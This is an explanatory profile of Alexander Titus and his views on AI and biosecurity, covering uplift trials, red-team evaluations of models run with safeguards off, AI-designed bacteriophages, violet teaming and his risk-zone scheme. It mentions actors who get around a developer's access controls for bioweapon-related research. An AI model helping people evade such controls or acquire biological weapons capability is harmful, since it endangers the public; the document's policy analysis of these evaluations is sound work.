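# Alexander Titus on AI, Biotechnology and Biosecurity Risk

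## Who is Alexander Titus, and where does he set out his views?

Alexander J. Titus is an American biomedical data scientist whose work combines biotechnology, artificial intelligence and national security. He was the first head of biotechnology at the US Department of Defense, and since 2022 he has served on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created. In April 2026 he became head of Vigilance, the biosecurity division of the drug discovery company Alloy Therapeutics. Biosecurity means protection against harmful biological agents, whether they arise naturally, escape from a laboratory or spread through deliberate attack. Titus argues that governments should measure the biological risk from AI against what people can already do without it, and tighten oversight as the measured risk grows.

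### Career

Titus earned his doctorate in quantitative biomedical sciences at Dartmouth College. According to his official U.S. Department of Defense biography, *Alexander Titus*, he studied machine learning in biology there, as well as the computational epigenetics of cancer, roughly the statistical study of the chemical marks that turn genes up or down in tumours. He also worked at Amazon, on the team behind the Alexa voice assistant, and at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA founded to bring commercial technology to American intelligence agencies. At In-Q-Tel he worked on the secure handling of genomic data. In *Ep 01*, the first edition of his newsletter, Titus includes a period "in the U.S. Intelligence Community" among his jobs. His official biographies list no post inside an intelligence agency, so he probably meant In-Q-Tel.

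After working as a consultant at McKinsey & Company, Titus joined the Defense Department as Assistant Director for Biotechnology, in the office that oversees military research and engineering. The post was new and fairly senior, equivalent to a deputy assistant secretary of defense according to UNH Manchester's profile, *Alexander Titus*. According to a SynBioBeta interview from his time there, *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2019), his main task was a ten-year roadmap for keeping the military at the leading edge of biotechnology. His job included defense against biological attack, but he spent more of the interview on making things, from cleaner chemicals to buildings that grow. When the interviewer asked what kept him up at night, he answered, "Being left behind." He returns to this worry in his later writing on China and on American manufacturing.

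By June 2020 Titus had moved to the Advanced Regenerative Manufacturing Institute (ARMI), a New Hampshire non-profit working to build an industry in manufactured human cells and tissues. He was its chief strategy officer, and his job included technology for disaster preparedness. He then led AI and life-science work for public-sector customers at Google Cloud before joining Colossal Biosciences, a company trying to recreate extinct animals. His team there built AI tools to work out how genes produce physical traits. After Colossal he became a principal scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), in the AI division of its Information Sciences Institute. The institute's *Alexander Titus, Ph.D* lists his research themes, which ranged from the design of new biological systems to science policy and wildlife conservation.

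Titus's service on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) overlapped with these jobs. Leaders of the congressional armed services committees announced the commission's first appointments, including his, in March 2022. Its final report, delivered in April 2025, called for heavy federal investment in biotechnology. The commission's official biography, *Dr. Alexander Titus*, also lists him as vice president for AI and machine learning at Avidity Biosciences, a developer of RNA medicines, and as research faculty at USC during his time as a commissioner.

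### Vigilance, and who has paid him

Alexander Titus heads the Vigilance Division of Alloy Therapeutics, which supplies other companies with technology for discovering antibodies, cell therapies and genetic medicines. Alloy Therapeutics (2026) announced the new division two weeks before Titus wrote of "my work at Vigilance" on 14 April 2026 in *Tech, Policy, and our Lives*, the podcast feed that also carries the text of his essays. Vigilance is meant to apply Alloy's technology to sudden biological threats. It plans to use AI to speed up the development of treatments and to try to make their supply chains more robust, working with partners that include governments and philanthropies. Alloy Therapeutics' *Leadership* page lists Titus as chief executive of Vigilance and chief technology officer of the whole company. The division's chief scientist, Megan Frisk, previously worked at the White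 House National Security Council and the State Department.

Titus explained the move in The Connected Ideas Project's *Biosecurity with a Builder Hat On*, an essay from the same month. He argues that AI and laboratory automation are making biological capability cheaper and quicker to create, while institutions still take about as long to organise a response. If that is right, he says, the traditional defence of controlling access to dangerous capability becomes increasingly unreliable, and the aim has to shift from preventing every misuse to being ready for whatever happens. For Titus, readiness means connecting drug discovery, manufacturing and regulatory expertise before an outbreak begins. He says he had done the same kind of work at the Defense Department and at Avidity.

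The argument is serious, but it is also an argument for buying what Vigilance sells, and much of Titus's career has had a commercial side. Amazon and Google sell AI, and Colossal, Avidity and Alloy are biotechnology companies that use it. ARMI is a non-profit, but it exists to grow an industry. The Defense Department, USC and the NSCEB had no product to sell. Titus also founded his own firm, the In Vivo Group, and The Connected Ideas Project has advertised his consulting and advisory services to its subscribers.

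These interests partly conflict. A cloud provider or drug developer would generally prefer light rules on biological AI, whereas a biosecurity business does better when governments are worried about outbreaks and have money to spend on countermeasures. His employment may therefore not fully explain his calm about AI. His views match these interests most closely in his preference for rapid response over control of access, so on that point it makes sense to rely on evidence from people outside the countermeasures business. Titus has been fairly open about his roles. When he wrote about the NSCEB's final report, The Connected Ideas Project carried a notice that he was a commissioner and was writing in a personal capacity.

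### Where he publishes

His earlier outlet was Bioeconomy.XYZ, an online publication he founded to explain biotechnology to the public. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, also put his views before a US Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". A third route has been the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the Academies to study how AI could raise or reduce biological risk, and what follows for national security when developers train models on data that the government owns or paid for. Titus, in *Ep 03*, reported that he belonged to the study group. He relies on the resulting report in his arguments, so he is partly citing a project of his own.

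Most of his arguments now appear in The Connected Ideas Project, a Substack newsletter. He says in its *Ep 42* (2025) that he launched it in the autumn of 2024 as a weekly experiment. The early editions closely followed events in Washington, and Titus wrote about the NSCEB's papers on biological data and gene synthesis, the Biological Weapons Convention, and a White House memorandum on AI and national security. By mid-2025 he was publishing every Tuesday and Friday, but at the end of June he cut back to make room for other projects. One of these was *Echoes of Tomorrow*, a four-volume science fiction series published between October and December 2025.

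The newsletter has since broadened, and *About The Connected Ideas Project* lists a different theme for each working day, including career advice and serialised fiction. The essays relevant to AI and biology are the Tuesday ones, on technology and policy. In January 2026 Titus began a connected series of these on a "science of responsible innovation", which is the closest he comes to a systematic account of his views. Two terms recur in it. Proportionality is his principle that the strictness of oversight should match the size and reversibility of the possible harm, or, in the words of one subtitle, that governance should scale "with risk, not with rhetoric". Governance latency is his name for the time between a system's harmful behaviour and an effective response to it. At the end of February he wrote about a new study of how much AI helps people at the laboratory bench, and from March he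 wrote mostly about industrial subjects, such as drug manufacturing and the BIOSECURE Act, a law that restricts federal purchases from certain foreign biotechnology companies.

Each Tuesday essay has an audio version, usually a conversation about the text between two artificial hosts, generated by Google's NotebookLM. The hosts paraphrase the essay, so only the written essays are good evidence of what Titus thinks.

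### The ideas behind the argument

*Computing in the Life Sciences* (Donkor, Walsh and Titus, 2024) is the best of Titus's publications for vocabulary. This survey defines terms that biologists and officials tend to use interchangeably. AI is the broad category of machines that imitate human intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI in which algorithms improve through experience, and deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is a deep learning system that learns from text, and it answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language.

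The survey's other main category is the biological design tool, an AI model that learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological systems. The most famous is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment is slow, but AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. Other tools propose new protein sequences, help to design vaccines, or suggest changes to an organism's genes. The two categories overlap. Donkor and his co-authors classify models of protein and DNA sequences as LLMs because they borrow the same methods, but these models belong with the design tools because they learn from biological data and produce biological predictions and designs.

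The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of system would help different people. An LLM can explain existing knowledge to someone who lacks training. A design tool is meant for people who already know what to ask for and can judge the result, and it might give them something new. The distinction is weaker when an LLM can operate a design tool for its user, which was much less common at the time of the survey, June 2024.

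Both kinds are dual use, which means that people can use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. Gene therapists, for example, use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. A tool that makes such a virus better at entering cells is valuable in a hospital, but it would also worry a biosecurity official. The legitimate uses are extensive and include most of what Titus and others call the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that rests on biological research, materials and manufacturing. Any rule strict enough to hinder an attacker will probably do the bioeconomy some harm too.

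Knowledge, however, is only part of what it takes to make a biological agent. A person also needs the organism itself, or the DNA to build it, as well as equipment, a place to work and practical skill. Living material dies, mutates or fails to grow for reasons that written protocols seldom cover, and laboratory workers learn to recognise these failures mainly by practice, often beside someone more experienced. Specialists call this skill tacit knowledge. Titus makes a similar point about defence when he writes of the gap "between having a sequence and having a solution". Scientists may read the genome of a new virus within days and still be a long way from a drug. An attacker who has only a design faces a similar gap. A good AI model can help a beginner work out what went wrong, but experiments are needed to measure how much AI helps, because a high score on a written test is weak evidence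 of it.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. Suppose 10 out of 100 beginners complete a laboratory procedure using the internet alone, and 15 out of 100 complete it when they also have an LLM. The uplift is five percentage points, but the success rate has also risen by half, so two honest people could describe the same result as small or alarming. Estimating risk from uplift also requires knowing how many people would try and how much damage a success would do, and no laboratory trial can measure either.

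Uplift also depends on the baseline, which is the capability or risk that exists without the AI system. The history in the survey shows that this baseline changes over time. Scientists were using computers for population genetics in the early 1950s, and by the mid-1990s anyone with an internet connection could search public databases of genetic sequences with a free program called BLAST. Both steps made biology easier for everybody, and neither involved a chatbot. If evaluators compare each new model only with the one before, every increase may look modest while the total becomes large.

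Titus's own statements on the risk differ in emphasis. When the National Academies' report came out, he wrote that the most immediate challenge was putting AI-driven biology to public use, not stopping AI from designing the next pandemic. In his essay on joining Vigilance, he describes barriers to biological capability that are falling faster than almost anyone expected a decade ago. The two statements fit together well enough if cheaper equipment and automation account for most of the fall, but much less well if AI does. A good deal of his position therefore depends on how much AI adds to existing biological risk, a question he keeps coming back to.

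## Does Titus think AI makes biological weapons easier to build?

Titus's view is roughly that AI has made biological weapons a little easier to build so far. He accepts that an LLM can pull together information an attacker would want, and in 2026 he accepted evidence that LLMs give beginners some help in the laboratory. He has not accepted that this greatly increases the danger, mainly because so few people had measured what an attacker could do without AI. That argument was strong in 2023 but is weaker now, partly because researchers have made some of the measurements he asked for, and partly because AI has since done something he thought was far off.

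### The baseline argument

In December 2023 Titus told the Senate forum that LLMs and biological design tools carry different risks and need different rules. LLMs matter most for producing and spreading an agent, while design tools are the more likely source of what he called an "unknown unknown", a threat so new that nobody has prepared for it. Limiting what chatbots may discuss would do little to stop an expert from designing a new virus, and limits on protein design tools would hinder drug developers while hardly affecting a beginner with a chatbot.

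He also urged the senators to keep asking, "How much does AI increase risk compared to a baseline?" A red team, a group that probes a system for ways to misuse it, might get a chatbot to explain something dangerous. The transcript alone cannot show how much the risk has risen, because an attacker might have found the same explanation with a search engine in ten minutes. Titus said he had asked numerous red-teamers how much of their material was already on the internet, and that to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison.

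This is a good argument about measurement, but a given person can't always find information that is on the internet. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, makes this point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He contrasts an LLM's ready-made answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Uplift is therefore a better measure than how much of the material is online.

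Titus conceded that nobody can prove an absence of risk, and he warned against underreacting as well as overreacting. But demanding baselines does not settle what a government should do before they exist. His advice for that period leaned towards holding back on new rules.

### Comparing AI with the internet

As of January 2024, the evidence supported Titus's view. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment in which people with LLMs wrote biological attack plans that were not significantly better than those of people with only the internet. In January 2024, OpenAI published a similar comparison with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and GPT-4 raised their scores too little to rule out chance.

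In 2025, the evidence shifted against Titus's view. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards off. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4, the company's best model at the time, made far fewer critical errors and scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, according to the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, so it released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution.

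*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar gap on computer-based tests. Beginners with LLMs had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, though their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for beginners without them. The advantage was very large on one coding task and absent on a test of long written answers about virology.

Plans and test answers don't show whether someone can do the laboratory work, where Titus expects most would-be attackers to fail. Anthropic had run a laboratory version in 2024 that found no sign of uplift, but it had only eight participants, too few to be conclusive. The internet-only participants did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks, and Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many suppose.

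### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test so far. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading LLMs of mid-2025, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that models the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic code, though the virus in the trial was a type used in gene therapy.

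Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the LLM group would occur by chance about three times in four. The difference in this main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance, is therefore not statistically significant.

They then ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that an LLM multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a cut of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

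In The Connected Ideas Project's *A New Study Taking Responsible Innovation From Benchmarks to Benchwork*, Titus praised the trial because "it measures". The trial was close to what he had asked the Senate forum for. He reported the null result plainly and mentioned the uncertainty, but his list of lessons for policymakers begins, "There is measurable uplift." He also gave the upper bound of about 2.6 and left out the lower one. This is a selective reading of the result. Researchers would not normally say they had measured an effect when its range includes zero benefit and even some harm.

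His case is stronger on partial progress. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. On that task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who kept up their attendance. One or two of so many outcomes could favor the LLM group by chance, but nearly all of them did. The LLM probably helped, though how much is uncertain.

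Titus also recommends that policymakers use the upper bound as a guide to how strict their rules should be. This is risky because Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and the models have improved since. The trial was also too small given the success rates it ended up with. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

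Even so, the result was lower than most specialists had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Their median guess was that 27% of the LLM group would finish the core sequence. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would roughly double their estimate if a future trial showed LLMs raising success fivefold. If they are right, even a big laboratory uplift would produce a smaller rise in overall risk, which is broadly how Titus thinks about it. These are only judgements, however, and the virologists made the least accurate predictions about the trial.

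Titus asked for six kinds of follow-up:

- trials longer than eight weeks
- a test of whether beginners can join the separate tasks into one project
- annual repeats of the same trial with newer models
- tests of interfaces that guide the user or catch errors
- a comparison of beginners with trained biologists
- records of errors, safety lapses and misplaced confidence, as well as success

Repeating the trial every year looks most urgent. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, during which AI companies kept releasing new models.

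Titus explained the gap between test scores and laboratory results mostly by saying that "biology is embodied", although he also mentioned wrong answers from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later examined the participants' chat records and found that wrong answers played a large part. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who got as far as requesting materials for one task, only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The 31 without a workable plan might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of how often beginners can do the practical part. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions. The trial's result may therefore already be out of date if poor advice held beginners back more than a lack of practical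 skill.

### A virus that was "far beyond" AI

Titus's views on design tools draw heavily on the National Academies' study of AI and biosecurity, whose committee he sat on. In March 2025 he described its report in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech*. He wrote that AI tools were most useful for design and did little to remove the physical obstacles to building and testing. He also said the data did not exist to train a model that could accurately predict how easily a virus would spread or how much disease it would cause. He called it "highly speculative" that AI would let amateurs develop sophisticated threats, and wrote that designing "a functional, novel virus", or making a pathogen much more virulent, remained "far beyond AI's current capabilities".

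The claim about novel viruses held for six months. In September 2025 the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* reported working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, whose complete genomes AI had designed. *Science* published the study, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some outcompeted the natural virus used as the template, and a mixture of the designed viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

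Titus could reply that he meant viruses that infect people, and that a small bacterial virus is a much easier target. This reply has some merit, because the designers started from a natural template and about 94% of the designs they built failed. The result also does not contradict most of his account, since nobody in this study predicted how a human disease would spread, and the team still had to build and test hundreds of candidates. But he did not originally limit the claim to human viruses. According to the preprint's abstract, nobody had yet tested whether such models could produce a working genome, so in March 2025 there was little basis for saying how far off that result was.

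In his 2023 statement, Titus gave as an example of evidence of danger a model that could generate "a pathogen with a new adaptive trait" unseen in nature, with experiments to confirm it. The bacteriophages clearly match two parts of this example, because AI generated the genomes and experiments confirmed that they work. They only partly match on the new trait. Their genomes do not occur in nature, and the mixture overcame resistance that had defeated the template, but natural bacteriophages also evolve ways around resistance. They are also not pathogens in the sense that worries biosecurity officials, since they do not infect people, animals or plants.

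On a strict reading, then, the study does not meet his criterion. But no responsible laboratory would make an AI-designed human pathogen just to test it for a new trait. The decisive evidence would probably come from a reckless experiment or an attack, too late to be useful. Harmless viruses are about as close as safe research can get, so it makes sense to count work on them as partial evidence now.

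It is uncertain how far the result applies to human viruses. The models' developers deliberately left out genetic data from viruses that infect humans. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Kovac's (2026) *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, call this commendable but think that further training on pathogen data could partly undo the exclusion. They say nobody knows how easy that would be.

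### Newer models and more skilled users

Some AI developers now rate the danger higher than Titus does. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. That is close to the scenario Titus called highly speculative in March 2025. Anthropic thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to make a new kind of weapon. It made the same judgement about the earlier Mythos 5, but called it much less clear than for previous models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

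These are a company's judgements about its own products, which it has reasons to present as both powerful and safe. Outside testing makes the latest change look somewhat less alarming. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's flagship model highly capable in biology but found no "distinct step change" from earlier models. However, that is a comparison with other AI, and the earlier models were already very good.

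Titus's old complaint also applies to some of the newest tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes tests of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent methods in computational biology or carry out a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests help show what the model can do on its own, but they do not compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. They also suggest that novice uplift may become a less useful measure, because the skill of the person giving the instructions matters less if an AI agent can run design tools and direct automated equipment.

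Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. A trained biologist can tell a good answer from a bad one, knows what to ask next and may need help with only one or two steps. Anthropic found some support for this concern in a 2026 trial of written planning tasks. PhD-level biologists with AI models scored 0.64, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

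Cases of apparent misuse suggest the same. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take them as a sign of imminent attack, but connected them with "state actors of concern" who regularly get around its access controls.

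On the other hand, beginners vastly outnumber experts, so even a small improvement in their chances could matter if enough of them wanted to do harm. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, which suggests that few skilled people want to carry one out. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The respondents saw help for less skilled actors as the main threat.

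Titus's proposed comparison of beginners with trained biologists would help settle this disagreement, but it will be harder to run than the first trial. As the METR essay points out, teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before.

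## How would he weigh the benefits of AI in biology against misuse?

Titus would count the lives lost to needless rules alongside the lives lost to misuse, and he would tighten oversight as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo. In 2023 he mostly warned about the harm overreacting could do. By 2026 he had a scheme for sorting technologies by risk that accounts for permanent mistakes in biology. The scheme is sensible in outline, but Titus hasn't said where the lines between its categories fall, and it works poorly for AI models that anyone can download.

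### Two ways to get it wrong

In his Senate statement, Titus described two errors a government could make. A false positive means overestimating the danger and restricting useful research, while a false negative means missing a real danger. He called needless restriction a "rarely discussed" doomsday scenario, in which people die because drug development has slowed, others go hungry because food production has stalled, and the economy grows more slowly than it could. He also argued that AI and automated laboratories might provide the quickest response to a new pathogen, so a rule that holds them back could weaken the defence against the attack it is meant to prevent.

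Titus is right that caution harms some people, including patients who die waiting for a drug. But society can recover from a delay more easily than from misuse, because it can later make up much of the lost progress, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a rule delays for two years a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year. The delay leads to 20,000 deaths, and the loss stops growing once the drug arrives. The rule would prevent as many deaths, on average, if it cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small. Titus's demand for measured risk is therefore hardest to meet for rare disasters, where a small change in risk matters most.

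The benefits are hard to measure too. In *Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation*, his slides for a National Academies meeting, Titus (2023) wrote that methods did not yet exist to quantify opportunity costs, the benefits lost to a restriction. He wanted researchers to measure both the benefits and the risks. Until they did, his warning about lost treatments was also largely a matter of judgement.

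American policy seems far from the restriction he feared. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, also wants to preserve America's lead in AI and biotechnology, but it describes current governance as fragmented and slow, with mostly voluntary safeguards on the leading AI models.

By January 2026 Titus had accepted that restricting AI in biology too little is a different kind of mistake from restricting it too much. In The Connected Ideas Project's *A Vignette*, he imagines a meeting between "accelerationists", who count the patients' lives lost with each month of delay, and "catastrophists", who worry about irreversible harm. He grants that the catastrophists have a point, because "You cannot roll back a release into the wild." But he replies that inaction is also risky. He argues that blanket restrictions would burden small laboratories and push informal work into countries with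 weaker oversight, while large companies with compliance departments carried on. This is plausible, but he names no case where it has happened.

### Violet teaming

Titus's first method for weighing the two sides was violet teaming. The idea came from Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who helped to test GPT-4 before its release, and Titus's Senate statement cites the 2023 *Wired* essay in which Ovadya set it out. Red teams attack a system and blue teams defend it. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, a March 2023 interview, Ovadya said that GPT-4 could also damage things outside the system, such as public trust. He wanted people to use the same technology to build defences for the institutions at risk, as far as possible before a model's release. One example was a tool that reads text to detect whether someone is using AI for fraud.

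Titus applied the idea to biology within months. In a July preprint, *Violet Teaming AI in the Life Sciences* (2023), he proposed pairing research on risk with research on opportunity. A fuller version, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed in August, written with Adam Russell of USC's Information Sciences Institute. It combines red teaming's search for weaknesses with blue teaming's protections and monitoring, and adds ethics and public benefit as aims of the design itself. A violet team would study how people and institutions use a model as well as what the model can produce, and would repeat the study as the model and its uses changed.

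In the Senate statement, Titus asked for a group drawn from far more fields than AI development and biosecurity. Economists would estimate the cost of acting and of not acting, and doctors and drug developers would explain how a rule might hinder treatment. The group would also hear from patients, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists.

The most concrete product Titus and Russell describe is a biological design tool with a built-in safety check. The tool would screen DNA and protein sequences during generation for risk factors such as virulence (how much disease an organism causes) and the ability to spread. Developers would compare it with an unrestricted version to see whether it remained useful for protein engineering while reducing the potential for misuse. The tool would also give reasons for its screening decisions.

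Such a check could catch sequences that biologists already know to be dangerous. New dangerous sequences are much harder to catch, because the tool would have to predict their virulence and spread, which Titus thought was out of reach in 2025. A skilled user who downloads an open model may also be able to remove the check.

Ovadya's version is mainly about protecting institutions from AI. Titus wants to protect the benefits of AI from excessive rules as well, so opportunity cost is central to his version. He also looks mostly to professionals in his 2023 list, whereas Ovadya has explored citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the people affected would help set the limits. Titus's version is more useful for choosing between policies, but only if someone can estimate the value of the benefits a rule would prevent.

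Titus has since used the term "violet teaming" more loosely. He describes the novice trial as violet teaming in practice, although it measured uplift and did not develop a defence or assess any benefit.

### The first workshop

Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, describe a pilot workshop that was, to their knowledge, the first practical use of violet teaming. Titus advised on its design. The workshop was about AI for disease surveillance that looks for any organism in samples from people and the environment, instead of testing for a fixed list of known pathogens.

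The organisers divided the experts into groups of four or five. They tried to give each group a surveillance researcher, a technical expert, someone with experience of running or advising government programmes, and a security specialist. Each group followed one hypothetical technology through three sessions, with about an hour of discussion in each:

- as advisers to the Defense Department, they chose the AI capability that would help surveillance most
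- as well-funded attackers, they decided whether that capability was worth acquiring
- as government programme managers, they planned how to introduce it and deal with the weaknesses they had found

In the second session, the groups found these particular capabilities of little use for designing worse pathogens, the risk that public debate had concentrated on. Adding them made an attacker's plan slower and more complicated. The groups worried more about someone corrupting the data or hacking the system, causing false alarms that would hide a real attack or destroy trust in the results. One remedy was to phone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. The group revised another proposal after policy experts pointed out that it needed legal powers the agency did not have.

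Batalis and colleagues also noticed that people discussed misuse more openly when they knew from the start that they would later get a chance to fix the problems. Groups given vague scenarios spent time arguing about what to focus on, but their open-ended discussions also produced the most original ideas. The organisers recommend giving everyone more background beforehand, since conversations sometimes drifted when people were outside their own field.

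This is encouraging but weak evidence. The organisers judged their own exercise and did not compare it with an ordinary red team or expert meeting, which might have found the same problems. The categories of participants omit economists, ethicists and patients, whom Titus particularly wanted to include. The format also rests on the assumption that the technology is worth having, since it begins with benefits and ends with implementation. The organisers recommend it especially for technologies that people will want or deploy regardless of the risk. The format can improve a surveillance system, but it is a poor way to decide whether someone should build a dangerous tool.

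### Green, orange and red

Titus sets out a more general method in his 2026 essays on the "science of responsible innovation". In the first, The Connected Ideas Project's *The Science of Responsible Innovation*, he compares responsibility with computer security, which companies learned to build in from the start because late fixes kept failing. He wants measurable indicators of risk, gradual deployment, and violet teams with enough authority to change a company's plans. He also adds to his 2023 position by accepting that a developer should sometimes delay a product until regulators and other institutions can handle it.

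In The Connected Ideas Project's *The Collapse of Proportionality*, he defines proportionality as reasoning together about the size of a harm, its likelihood, its reversibility, and who bears the harm and who gains. He turns this into a sorting scheme in The Connected Ideas Project's *Zones of Proportionality*, published in February 2026, but the four questions there are slightly different:

1. How severe could the harm be?
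2. How reversible are the consequences?
3. How tightly is the system coupled to other systems, so that a failure could spread?
4. How many people have the capability?

The answers place a technology in one of three zones.

| Zone | Possible harm | Examples from AI and biology | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Minor, contained and easy to reverse | Tools that suggest hypotheses; computer simulations with no direct physical effect | Light monitoring, with no permission needed |
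| Orange | Moderate to high, and partly reversible | AI-assisted discovery combined with controlled synthesis; dual-use tools | Audits, access controls, gradual release, human supervision and a way to roll back |
| Red | Severe, hard to reverse and likely to spread through connected systems | Capabilities that enable large-scale biological harm | Strict access controls, formal approval, international coordination and non-proliferation norms |

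The four questions no longer cover likelihood or the question Titus put to the senators about how much AI adds to a baseline. A model that repeats a textbook could therefore end up in the same zone as one that gives an attacker something new, if the worst outcome is the same. Titus probably still wants officials to consider likelihood, since he lists it in the earlier essay, but the scheme would be better if it included both questions.

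One of his green examples is also doubtful. He includes models that need an expert to interpret them and cannot act on their own. These limits are reassuring about beginners, but much less so about a malicious biologist.

### One model in two settings

Titus argues that the zone depends on the setting as well as the technology. His example in The Connected Ideas Project's *Who Decides the Zone of Proportionality?* is a model that ranks drug targets, the molecules in the body that a medicine might act on. He says the model may be low risk and highly reversible inside a regulated drug company. If the developer releases it openly and people combine it with automated synthesis under weak oversight, it may move quickly towards red.

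The four questions help explain the change. In the company, a bad prediction mostly wastes money, because a drug must still pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before it reaches the market. Scientists review the model's suggestions before anyone makes anything, only staff have access, and managers can withdraw the model. After an open release, nobody can retrieve the copies, anyone can use the model for any purpose, and automated equipment leaves fewer people between a design and a physical product.

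Making a pathogen takes much more than a ranking of drug targets, so most of the extra danger would come from the other tools a user connects to the model. Titus also changes the access, equipment and oversight together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. If the equipment had reliable safeguards, the open model might belong in orange.

Open release is a serious problem for the scheme because Titus relies on reclassification. He says that technologies move between zones and that someone should have the authority to move them. This works for a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can add restrictions or switch it off. But if officials move a downloadable model from green to red, the copies remain on people's computers. It would be safer to classify such a model before release, based on the most dangerous way people could plausibly use it. That would sometimes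 mean withholding a useful research tool because of what others might add to it later, and Titus does not say how much loss to research he would accept. He does warn against what he calls "zone laundering", in which someone presents a system as a green tool although it is part of a riskier process.

### Where are the lines, and who draws them?

Titus gives no numerical thresholds, such as how many deaths make a harm severe. He also does not say which zone applies when a harm would be severe but few people have the capability. Two officials who accept his scheme could therefore put the same model in different zones.

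European regulators have a similar problem, because proportionality is a binding principle of EU law. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, consider how much testing a regulator may demand from an AI developer. Their article, published in *Science*, applies three legal requirements to each test:

- **Suitable:** the test provides enough useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, relevant to the specific danger, scientifically rigorous and able to detect changes in performance.
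- **Necessary:** no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given the model's risk and the developer's size.

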